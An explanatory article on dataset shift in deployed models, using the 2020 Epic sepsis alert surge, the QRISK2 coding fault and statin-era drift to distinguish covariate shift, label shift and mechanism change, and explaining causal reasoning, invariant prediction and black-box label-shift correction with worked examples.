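# When a deployed AI system's behaviour shifts: telling a changed world from a failing model, and deciding whether to adapt

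## A changed output rate and its possible causes

A machine-learning model learns a rule from past cases and applies it to new ones. After release, its weights, the numbers that encode the rule, often stay fixed for months or years, and the model is then called frozen. Its outputs can still change because the cases it receives change. Researchers call a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use *dataset shift*. The model's operators then have to work out whether the new outputs are right for the new conditions or a sign of failure, and whether to leave the model alone, correct it or retrain it. This problem arises for any deployed model, from hospital risk scores to language models trained to refuse certain requests. Many well-documented examples come from medicine, since hospitals often record both a model's prediction and what later happened to the patient.

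### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

Sepsis is organ failure brought on by infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, scores a patient's record from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. The original version is a regression with fixed coefficients, so the same record always gets the same score.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020 and aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day, so a rise in their figures means that more patients triggered alerts, not that the same patients triggered more alerts within a day.

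| Days from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The weekly share of patients with an alert rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. Total weekly alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients in hospital (the census) fell by 35%.

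Part of the rise in the share comes from the smaller denominator. The census fell by 3,525 patients as hospitals cancelled elective surgery to make room. If none of those patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the rate from 9.4% (953/10,159) to 14.4% (953/6,634). The observed rate was 20.5% (1,363/6,634), so the smaller census explains at most 5.0 of the 11.2 percentage points, and the other 410 daily alerts need another explanation. That assumption is generous to the census explanation. If the missing patients had triggered alerts at the average rate, the remaining 6,634 would have produced about 622 alerts, and the unexplained excess would be 741.

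In the weekly figures, the two effects appear to have come one after the other. In the week after the first case, the census dropped by 1,237 while alerts barely moved, roughly as expected if hospitals sent home people who had not been triggering alerts. From day 14 to day 35, the census hardly changed and alerts rose by 44%. Wong and colleagues point to the cancelled operations and to a higher average severity of illness among the patients who remained. A fault in one hospital's data feed is a less likely cause because alerts rose across several health systems, although the pattern was mixed among the smaller hospitals.

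Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their results don't settle whether the extra alerts were right. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its alerts anyway, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, when nurses said they were getting more than they could handle. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* offers two possible explanations for the increase: patients were sicker, or the change in case mix had made the model worse.

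Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, are much more definite. They call the Michigan alerts "spurious" and write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them, Karandeep Singh, led the Michigan committee that oversees such models and is also an author of the 24-hospital study, so he was close to the events. But their letter gives no count of true and false alerts to support this judgement.

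Deciding whether a model has started to fail requires a definition of what it is supposed to predict. COVID-19, for example, can itself cause sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of admissions with a positive test at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. An alert for such a patient is correct if the model is meant to find sepsis of any kind, but false if it is meant to find bacterial sepsis, the kind that most hospital sepsis routines are built to treat. Even without a pandemic, the number of cases depends heavily on the definition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters and found sepsis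 in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of them.

### What caused the shift, and whether the outputs are still right

Discussions of cases like this one often confuse the question of what caused the outputs to shift with the question of whether the outputs are right for present conditions. Each question needs its own evidence, because the outputs may be right or wrong whatever caused the shift.

A model can perform about as well as before even when the world changes. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) followed a chest X-ray classifier through the first COVID-19 wave at a Canadian hospital system, using 239,235 images. A statistical test on the images and the model's outputs detected the disease's arrival after some delay, but the model's average performance over 14 findings stayed roughly level, so the alarm was not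 by itself evidence that the model had become worse. The average may slightly overstate the model's stability, since scores for individual findings moved more than the aggregate in the team's simulated shifts.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) made the same point in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* by altering the internal representations of two X-ray classifiers only along directions that the final layer ignores. A monitor on those representations raised an alarm in all six trials, although the classifiers' outputs matched the original outputs to about thirteen decimal places.

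In other cases the world changes and the model does fail, as happened with the spread of statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites an analysis of cardiovascular risk predictions in England. The predictions became steadily less accurate as cardiovascular disease grew rarer, a trend best explained by statin use.

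A service fault, meaning an error in the data feed, software, settings or hardware around a model, can look like either of these. British general practitioners use a calculator called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In April 2016 the software company TPP found that its version was mistranslating codes from patients' records. The MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, reported that some patients may have received scores that were too high or too low. The formula was sound, and according to Pulse's *QRISK2 Incident*, a notice to doctors, scores were unaffected if a doctor cleared the form and typed the data in by hand, or used the online calculator. The fault may have affected scores as far back as 2009, seven years before it was found.

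Someone who saw only the QRISK2 outputs might have wrongly concluded that the patients had changed or that the formula had gone out of date. An American model that predicted deaths in intensive care could also have been mistaken for an outdated one. Finlayson and colleagues report that its accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital switched record software, because the new system stored identical measurements in a slightly different form. Changing how the data entered the model allowed it to work with both systems. Language-model services have similar faults, in which a setting or a piece of serving software changes the answers while the weights stay the same.

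### Notation and definitions

A little notation makes the distinctions exact. Let x stand for the inputs to a model, such as a patient's age, temperature and laboratory results, and y for the outcome it predicts, such as whether the patient develops sepsis. P(x) is then the distribution of inputs, or how common each kind of patient is, and P(y) is the frequency of each outcome. P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs: how likely sepsis is in a patient with these readings. P(x|y) runs the other way and gives the probability of the readings in a patient who has, or does not have, sepsis. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits in two ways:

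P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

A frozen model gives each input x a score f(x). If the software around the model is working, the alert rate is the probability that f(x) reaches the threshold, which depends only on the distribution of inputs, P(x). A jump in alerts from 9% to 21% therefore shows that the mix of inputs has changed, but not whether patients with a given set of readings are as likely to have sepsis as before. A steady output rate is also weak evidence that a model still works. If a new treatment lowers the risk for people whose recorded readings stay the same, the scores and the alert rate won't change, but more of the alerts will be wrong.

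Three kinds of world change matter most, and they differ in which of these quantities stays fixed.

*Covariate shift* means that P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, if a hospital cancels elective surgery, its average patient will be sicker, but a patient with the same readings will have the same risk as before. A higher alert rate is then correct. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the condition on P(y|x) and applying the term to any change in the inputs, because in practice an unmeasured factor often changes both distributions. That may well be true of hospitals, but the stricter sense is more useful for diagnosing a shift, because it identifies a part of the learned rule that still holds.

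*Label shift* means that P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. In winter more people have influenza, but each case brings the same fever and cough as in summer. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) calls this "prior probability shift" and notes that it also arises by design, when researchers include extra patients with a rare disease in the training data. Label shift changes P(y|x), which by Bayes' rule equals P(x|y)P(y)/P(x). When influenza becomes more common, a given cough is more likely to mean influenza, and a model trained on summer patients will underestimate that probability.

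*Mechanism change* means that causes produce their effects differently, so a relation the model learned no longer holds. For example, once many people take statins, a patient with a given history is less likely to have a heart attack than a patient with the same history used to be. Researchers often call this "concept drift". *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* defines that term more broadly, as a change over time in the relationship between inputs and the target. This definition also covers label shift, which alters P(y|x) without any change in how the disease works.

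Finlayson and colleagues attribute the Michigan alerts both to changes in patients' demographic characteristics and to an altered link between fever and bacterial sepsis. A change in demographics alone would be covariate shift, and the extra alerts could then have been right. An altered link would be a mechanism change. Bacterial sepsis still caused fever, but a new virus now caused it too, so fever had become weaker evidence of a bacterial infection. Both changes could have happened at once, and only outcomes for the patients who triggered alerts would show how much each contributed.

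*Calibration*, one measure of how good a model's outputs are, is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of a thousand patients a 6% risk of sepsis, about sixty of them should develop it. A score can be useful without being calibrated. Dutta and colleagues point out that in the updated version of the Epic model, a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

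*Discrimination* is a model's ability to rank cases with the outcome above cases without it, for example patients who will develop sepsis above those who will not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Halving every score would ruin a model's calibration but would not change its AUROC, because the ranking would stay the same.

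*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the original Epic model, compared with the company's reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model may therefore have been raising many poor alerts in ordinary times as well. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for its successor at four health systems. However, at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

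### The possible responses

An operator who sees a model's outputs shift can keep the model, correct its outputs, retrain it or switch it off. The right choice depends partly on the type of shift, because each type leaves a different part of the learned rule intact.

Keeping the model unchanged is a serious option, and Dockès and colleagues recommend including it as a baseline in any test on data from the new population. They trained models to predict whether participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, smoked, and then tested them on people of a different age range. Giving more weight to the training cases that most resembled the new population improved a simple linear model but made a more flexible one worse, because the flexible model had already learned a rule that worked for both young and old.

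Output correction happens after the model produces its score. Recalibration adjusts the probabilities without relearning how the model ranks cases, and a hospital can also move the threshold for sending an alert. Finlayson and colleagues suggest recalibration when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining if that is not enough. Retraining refits some or all of the model's weights on newer data. Finlayson and colleagues recommend it after a new treatment comes in, but it has to wait for data from after the treatment's adoption. For a service fault, the fix may be outside the model, as it was with QRISK2, where retraining on wrongly translated records would have built the error into the weights.

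Switching a model off is the quickest response, but it also removes any correct alerts. Finlayson and colleagues list temporary deactivation alongside retraining as responses to sudden events such as a new disease. Deactivation may be justified even if the model has not failed. Wong and colleagues observe that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and nurses at Michigan complained about the number of alerts. A hospital that can answer only some of its alerts might reasonably pause them, or raise the threshold, before anyone knows how many were right.

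## Causal direction and which part of a learned rule survives

When a model's inputs change, its operators need to know whether P(y|x), the rule the model learned, still holds. That depends partly on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. A calculator of ten-year heart risk predicts an effect from causes such as age and smoking. A diagnostic model mostly does the reverse, inferring a disease from the symptoms it causes. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) called these tasks causal and anticausal prediction, and argued that a change in the inputs affects them differently.

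### Independence of cause and mechanism

Schölkopf and colleagues consider a single cause C and a single effect E, with E = φ(C, N), where φ is a fixed function and N is noise, which stands for everything else that influences the effect. Together, φ and the noise determine P(E|C), which they call the mechanism. They assume that the mechanism and the distribution of the cause, P(C), carry no information about each other, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. They also assume that no hidden factor influences both C and E.

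*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates the idea with weather stations. Altitude affects temperature through the same physics in Austria and Switzerland, so P(temperature | altitude) should be similar in both countries even if their stations are at different heights. P(altitude | temperature) depends on both the physics and the placement of the stations, so a change in either will alter it. If one country has put more of its stations on mountains, for example, a reading of 5 °C there is more likely to come from a high station.

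The same reasoning applies to a model that predicts y from x. If x causes y, then P(y|x) is the mechanism, and a change in P(x) (covariate shift) is no reason to doubt it. If y causes x, the mechanism is P(x|y). The rule the model learns, P(y|x), then also depends on the class frequencies P(y), so a change in those frequencies (label shift) alters it.

Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwriting, where the intention to write a 7 causes the image that a model has to classify. If people start writing more 7s, a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 is more likely than before to be a 7, even if they form each digit as they always have.

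Predicting effects from causes protects a rule only against changes in the inputs. The English cardiovascular models predicted disease from risk factors, but they still became less accurate as statins spread, because the drugs changed the mechanism linking the two.

A model may need refitting even when P(y|x) is stable. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that an algorithm with limited data may favour a simple function that fits well only where training cases were common. Suppose that risk rises gently until age 70 and steeply afterwards, and that nearly all of a clinic's training patients were between 40 and 60. A straight line will fit them well. If the clinic later sees 80-year-olds, the line will put their risk far too low, even though the true relation between age and risk has not changed. Refitting with more weight on the few older patients may help, as reweighting helped the simple model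 in the UK Biobank experiment.

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) show in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* that when x causes y and P(y|x) is unchanged, a model's excess error on the new population shrinks in proportion to k/m, where m is the number of labelled training cases and k is the number of quantities needed to describe P(y|x). This result requires that every input in the new population could also have occurred in the old one, so it doesn't cover 80-year-olds if the training data excluded everyone over 60.

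### The same rise in coughing from different causes

An example with one yes-or-no symptom shows why the inputs alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a clinic's model predicts an infection from whether the patient has a cough. In the training data, 10% of patients are ill, and 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy have a cough. So 26% of all patients cough (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20), and the risk of illness given a cough is 0.08/0.26, or about 31%.

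Later, 44% of patients cough. The frozen model still gives each patient who coughs a risk of 31%. Whether that is right depends on why coughing has become more common.

- **Selection.** The clinic has started inviting more people with coughs from the population it always served. A person with a cough is as likely to be ill as before, so the risk is still 31%.
- **Outbreak.** The infection has spread to 40% of patients, and it causes coughing as often as it did. Then 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 44% cough, and the risk given a cough is 0.32/0.44, or 73%.
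- **Smoke.** Wildfire smoke makes 40% of healthy people cough, while illness is no more common. Then 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 44% cough, and the risk given a cough is 0.08/0.44, or 18%.

| | Ill | Ill who cough | Healthy who cough | All who cough | Risk given cough | Risk given no cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10% | 80% | 20% | 26% | 31% | 3% |
| Selection | 15% | 90% | 36% | 44% | 31% | 3% |
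| Outbreak | 40% | 80% | 20% | 44% | 73% | 14% |
| Smoke | 10% | 80% | 40% | 44% | 18% | 4% |

Illness causes the cough in every row, but selection leaves P(y|x) unchanged because the clinic chose people by the input, the cough. An anticausal rule can therefore survive a change in its inputs, but whether it does depends on how the inputs changed.

If selection caused the shift, the clinic should leave the model alone. In an outbreak, it can keep what the model learned about how often ill and healthy people cough, and replace only the 10% prior in Bayes' rule. When there is smoke, it has to relearn how often healthy people cough. A wrong guess can be worse than doing nothing. If the clinic corrected for an outbreak when the cause was smoke, it would raise the predicted risk from 31% to 73%, when the true figure was 18%.

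A symptom can still help detect a disease after P(x|y) changes, even if it becomes weaker evidence. In the smoke case, a patient with a cough is five times as likely to be ill as one without, down from eleven times in training. Finlayson and colleagues believe fever similarly became weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis in 2020. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) write in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that a symptom is of no use for detecting a disease if the shift affects how the disease produces it, which is too strong as a general rule.

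### What could break the tie

Knowledge from outside the data is often the easiest way to tell these cases apart. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Butler and colleagues add a node for the shift, with arrows to whatever it alters. In the clinic example, an outbreak would have an arrow to illness, and smoke would have an arrow to coughing. Staff who can smell the smoke have information that isn't in the data on coughs.

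Butler and colleagues give a fictional example in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. The inputs have a different distribution there, so investigators reweight the training cases to match, which barely helps. They then learn that the hospital uses different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right fix is to calibrate the measurements.

The operator usually can't work out the causal graph from the same data. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) gives the example of a reported correlation between storks and human births in European countries. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might influence both. Without further assumptions, data on the two quantities alone fit all three explanations equally well.

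Even the right graph may not identify what changed. The clinic can know that illness causes coughing without knowing whether it faces an outbreak or smoke. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen propose, as a hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually affect only one or a few mechanisms. This counts against selection, which alters all three of the numbers behind the clinic's data, but it doesn't separate an outbreak from smoke, because each alters only one. The change also can't be explained solely by the infection causing coughing more often. With only 10% of patients ill, the overall coughing rate would reach just 28% even if every ill patient coughed.

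A few labels, meaning cases with a known outcome, can help distinguish these three situations when the graph can't. If the clinic tests 20 coughing patients, it should find about 15 ill in an outbreak, 6 after selection and 4 when there is smoke. That will usually identify an outbreak, but the other two counts are too close to tell apart. With 100 tests, the expected counts are 73, 31 and 18, which are usually far enough apart to distinguish all three. The clinic has to choose randomly among coughing patients, because testing only the sickest would make any of these situations look like an outbreak.

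Richer inputs can sometimes be used to locate the change without labels, but only with an extra assumption. Schölkopf and colleagues call this "localizing distribution change". They assume additive noise, which means the effect equals some function of the cause plus noise that doesn't depend on the cause. Suppose healthy people have a temperature of about 37 °C and ill people about 39 °C, with the same bell-shaped variation around each. A chart of everyone's readings will then have two humps. In an outbreak, the hump at 39 °C grows and the other shrinks, but their widths stay the same. If the thermometers become less precise, both humps widen but the share of patients in each stays the same, so the readings alone are enough to tell the two changes apart.

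The effect is the sum of two independent quantities, φ(C) and the noise N, so its distribution is the convolution of P(φ(C)) and P(N). If the noise is Gaussian and P(φ(C)) can't be split into such a convolution, removing the widest Gaussian that still leaves a valid distribution separates the two. Schölkopf and colleagues offer only "rough ideas" for doing this. The method also requires that φ is unchanged and that only one of the two distributions has changed. Something like smoke, which affects healthy people but not the ill, would break the independence assumption because the noise would then depend on the cause.

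This doesn't work for a yes-or-no cough, because the clinic observes one number, 44%, and has three unknowns: the share who are ill and the rate of coughing in each group. Wu and colleagues point out that mixtures of yes-or-no variables are generally not identifiable, meaning that different underlying values produce the same data. Many continuous mixtures are identifiable, except that the data don't show which hump belongs to the ill. Wu and colleagues prove that when the mixture is identifiable and its mathematical form is known, enough unlabelled cases from the new population can drive the excess error in anticausal prediction to zero, even if both P(y) and P(x|y) have changed. In causal prediction, no quantity of unlabelled inputs can correct for a change in P(y|x).

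### Evidence from unlabelled data

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the asymmetry indirectly, through semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. If x causes y, a better estimate of P(x) should not improve the estimate of P(y|x), so the unlabelled cases should not help. If y causes x, they may help, since clusters in the inputs may correspond to classes, as the two humps of temperature readings do.

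They sorted datasets from three published comparisons by causal direction and looked at where unlabelled data had helped, without running new experiments. The clearest result comes from 31 regression datasets. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven that they judged anticausal (p = 0.0156), but made little difference on the nine they judged causal (p = 0.65). The classification results showed the same pattern, but only one of eight datasets in one comparison and three of 26 in another were causal.

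The p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest that a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven datasets (2 × ½⁷). The high p-value for the nine causal datasets doesn't show that unlabelled data have no effect there. Schölkopf and colleagues call their categories "subjective", and they counted a dataset as causal if they believed the link ran mainly from x to y. They assigned the categories before they analysed the results, at least for the regression datasets.

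More importantly, these comparisons involved no shift between training and use, so they don't show how often the rule in a deployed causal model survives a real change in its inputs. They do support the premise that cause and mechanism are independent, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen report similar findings for language tasks.

### Models that use both causes and effects

Most medical models use risk factors and symptoms together, so they are neither purely causal nor purely anticausal. von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, work out what happens when causes x_C influence the outcome y, which in turn produces effects x_E. The probability of the outcome is then

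P(y | x_C, x_E) = P(y | x_C) P(x_E | y) / Σ P(y′ | x_C) P(x_E | y′),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome y′. The distribution of the causes, P(x_C), doesn't appear. If that distribution is all that changes, the whole rule survives, including the part that uses symptoms.

In the clinic example, recording the cause of the outbreak, household exposure, turns label shift into covariate shift. Suppose that 30% of people who live with an infected person are ill, compared with 5% of everyone else. If 20% of patients live with an infected person, then 10% of all patients are ill, as in training. If that share rises to 60%, then 20% of patients are ill. The risk given a cough rises from 31% to 50%, so a model that uses only the cough now underestimates the risk. A model that also uses exposure gives 63% for an exposed patient with a cough and 17% for an unexposed one, and both figures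 are correct before and after the change.

This protection disappears if the change acts directly on the effects, as smoke does. This is why von Kügelgen and colleagues require that the shift not directly influence x_E.

A developer can use the outcome's effects as predictors or leave them out, and *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction models* (2024) describes both approaches. Lemmon and colleagues chose predictors that are direct causes or effects of the outcome, or that belong to its Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. Piccininni's approach keeps only the causes. This makes the model less accurate under present conditions but protects it against changes in how the effects arise.

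### Hidden common causes

Everything so far assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the inputs and the outcome. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) examines what happens without that assumption. One of its examples is a model that predicts whether a household receives food stamps, an American benefit for buying food. A state's economic policies may affect both household income and who gets the benefit. If such a hidden factor changes, P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x) can all change, even though each underlying mechanism stays the same. In that case, the covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions both fail.

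Reddy and colleagues simulated data from several environments, each with its own distribution. Within every environment, y increased with x, but a linear model trained on the pooled data learned that y decreased with x, an instance of Simpson's paradox. The model recovered the right direction when it also received summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean and spread of x. Adding a variable related to the hidden factor improved it further. They conclude that a model facing this kind of shift should learn relations specific to each environment, which is an argument against using one fixed rule everywhere.

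It is less certain how common the problem is. Reddy and colleagues found that all four distributions differed between environments in eight benchmark datasets. They read this as a sign of hidden confounding, but several unrelated changes at once could produce the same pattern. Their figures for the change in P(y|x) also look unreliable, because for seven of the datasets they estimate that knowing the environment adds about 2 units of information about a yes-or-no outcome, when the maximum is 1 bit.

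### Searching for relations that hold in every environment

Developers who can't draw the causal graph can still look for relations that hold across several hospitals, states or years, if they have data from them. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, searches for a set of inputs for which P(y | inputs) is the same in every environment. If the outcome's mechanism is stable and all its causes are recorded, those causes are one such set.

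Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, extends the idea to inputs such as images, where individual pixels have no causal meaning. It learns a representation φ(x) and a classifier f that takes φ(x) as input. Training minimises total error over all environments, on the condition that the same f is the best possible classifier for φ(x) in each one.

Skin cancer detection shows what IRM is intended to do. Butler and colleagues describe dermatologists who mark suspicious lesions before photographing them, so that a model can learn to associate the marks with cancer. Marking habits vary between clinics, and so does the best weight to put on a mark. If the representation includes the marks, no single classifier can be best at every clinic, so IRM should learn to leave them out.

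The theory behind these methods guarantees only worst-case performance. As Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, a model based on all the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error when the other variables may change by any amount. If the actual change is mild, a model that also uses unstable relations may well predict better.

Nastl and Hardt then tested the idea on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, benefits and politics. They compared models that used every input with models that used only the inputs they were most confident were causes, and with models that used a broader selection of plausible causes. The models with every input were more accurate in all 16 tasks, in both the original setting and the new one, and they lost no more accuracy than the causal models when moved to the new setting. Adding effects of the outcome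 to the causal inputs improved accuracy in new settings, and IRM did no better overall than standard models restricted to the causal selections. Nastl and Hardt also cite Rosenfeld and colleagues, who had identified major cases in which IRM fails, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had found that no specialised method consistently beat ordinary training on image data.

Some of these comparisons were lopsided. For hospital mortality, the strict causal selection kept only 5 of 7,491 inputs, so a large loss of accuracy is unsurprising. But the broader selection kept 1,445 and still did worse than the full set.

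Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, dispute what the results mean for the theory. In the three datasets with the largest gaps, they found that many of the inputs labelled causal had the least stable relations with the outcome, while many of the others had stable ones. Either the labels were wrong or hidden factors affected these relations, so the theory's conditions didn't hold. This explains the result but doesn't make the method more reliable, because a developer choosing inputs would face the same uncertainty. Nastl and Hardt themselves say their findings contradict the realism of the theory's assumptions, not the theory itself.

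Machlanski and colleagues also tested the models on artificial data. They generated y from one causal input and several others, then reversed the sign of the others' relation with y in the test data. The model with every input did better when the relation stayed the same, and the causal model did better when it reversed. Since all the inputs help generate y, the experiment shows the value of avoiding relations that reverse, whether or not they are causal.

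Reversals of that kind may be rare in the standard benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a benchmark can test causal methods properly only if misleading correlations in the training data reverse or become much weaker in the test data. On other benchmarks, a model that uses every input will score best, even if it would be dangerous after a larger change.

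Later results still don't favour IRM on tabular data. Reddy and colleagues report that IRM averaged 64.9% accuracy in new environments, while XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, averaged 77.0%. They averaged over five random choices of training settings, which may penalise methods that need careful tuning, but the gap is wide. In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust (2026) considers it restrictive to assume that there are no hidden common causes, and proposes a different notion of invariance.

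Butler and colleagues recommend a more practical approach, which is to judge for each input which changes are likely. Their example is a model that predicts severe dementia within two years, partly from whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. In a clinic that prescribes donepezil only for advanced symptoms, a prescription strongly predicts severe dementia. A model trained there would overestimate the risk for patients at a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first signs. Before release, the developers could ask how each clinic prescribes it, and then leave the prescription out of the model or fit its effect separately for each clinic.

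## Correcting for changed class frequencies without new labels

Suppose a hospital trains a model in August to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for several months the model flags about 0.1% of new patients. In January it flags 5%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use this case in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* to ask whether the model is still accurate and how common pneumonia has become.

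The model is fixed, so the X-rays must have changed. Suppose the reason is label shift, meaning that more patients have pneumonia but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. The hospital can then estimate the new rate and correct the model's scores before it has any confirmed diagnoses from January. Label shift is a natural assumption because the disease causes the X-ray findings. If the assumption is false, the correction can do more harm than good.

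### From output counts to class frequencies

Lipton and colleagues call their method Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), because it uses a model's outputs and doesn't depend on how the model works. Let p stand for probabilities in the training population, q for probabilities in the new population, and ŷ for the class the model predicts. The method needs three assumptions:

1. The change is a label shift, so q(x|y) = p(x|y).
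2. Every class in the new population also appeared in the training data.
3. The model's confusion matrix, C, is invertible. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is the share of training cases that the model put in class i and that really belonged to class j. With two classes, the matrix is invertible as long as the model flags ill patients at a different rate from healthy ones.

The model's output depends only on the inputs. If each class still produces the same inputs, it must also still produce the same outputs, so q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). A model that flagged 90% of ill patients in training will still flag 90% of them, however many there are. Adding up over the classes gives the frequency of each output in the new population:

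q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y) = Σ p(ŷ, y) w(y), where w(y) = q(y)/p(y).

The hospital can count the new outputs to get q(ŷ), and it can get p(ŷ, y) from labelled training cases that it kept aside. Only the ratios w(y) are unknown. If μ is the list of new output frequencies, the equations become μ = Cw, so

w = C⁻¹μ.

Multiplying each ratio by the class's old frequency gives its new frequency.

Suppose a model flags 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and 5% of healthy ones (its false-positive rate), and that 10% of the training patients were ill. It flagged 13.5% of them (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05). It now flags 30.5%. Writing w₁ for the ratio for illness and w₀ for the ratio for health, the equations are

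0.305 = 0.090 w₁ + 0.045 w₀

0.695 = 0.010 w₁ + 0.855 w₀.

The solution is w₁ = 3 and w₀ = 0.78, so illness is three times as common as before and its prevalence is now 30%. With two classes, a shortcut is to subtract the false-positive rate from the new positive rate and divide by the difference between sensitivity and the false-positive rate: (0.305 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.30.

The same arithmetic suggests that more than 5% of the January patients have pneumonia, as Lipton and colleagues suspect. If the model catches 60% of pneumonia cases and flagged 0.1% of all patients in training, it must have flagged about 0.04% of those without pneumonia. For it to flag 5% of patients now, about 8.3% must have pneumonia.

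The ratios also correct individual scores. By Bayes' rule, a calibrated score s becomes

s w₁ / (s w₁ + (1 − s) w₀).

A patient with a score of 0.40 in the example now has a risk of 1.20/(1.20 + 0.47), or 0.72. This correction is a form of recalibration, so the model's AUROC stays the same.

Lipton and colleagues instead corrected their models by retraining them on the original data, weighting each case by the ratio for its class. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, warn that this may work poorly for large neural networks. The formula also takes much less computation, but it needs calibrated scores, while BBSE's estimate of the class frequencies does not.

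### Sampling error

Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the squared error of the estimated ratios is at most

(c/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

Here, n is the number of labelled cases used to estimate the confusion matrix, m is the number of new unlabelled cases, k is the number of classes and c is a constant. The term ‖w‖² grows with the size of the shift, so a large shift takes more labelled cases to estimate well. The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, σ, measures how well the model separates the classes. If the model doesn't separate two classes at all, σ is zero and the method fails.

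Even for a perfect model, σ is no larger than the frequency of the rarest class. In the August pneumonia model that frequency is 0.001, so 1/σ² is at least a million. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise developers to train on equal numbers of cases from each class when they can choose the cases.

With two classes, a weak model makes the prevalence estimate less precise. If the 30.5% comes from 200 patients, its standard error is about 3.3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.85, the gap between the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, gives a standard error of 3.8 points for the prevalence. A model with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 35% has a gap of only 0.25, and the standard error for the prevalence would be 14 points. Both prevalence standard errors leave out any error in the measured sensitivity and false-positive rate.

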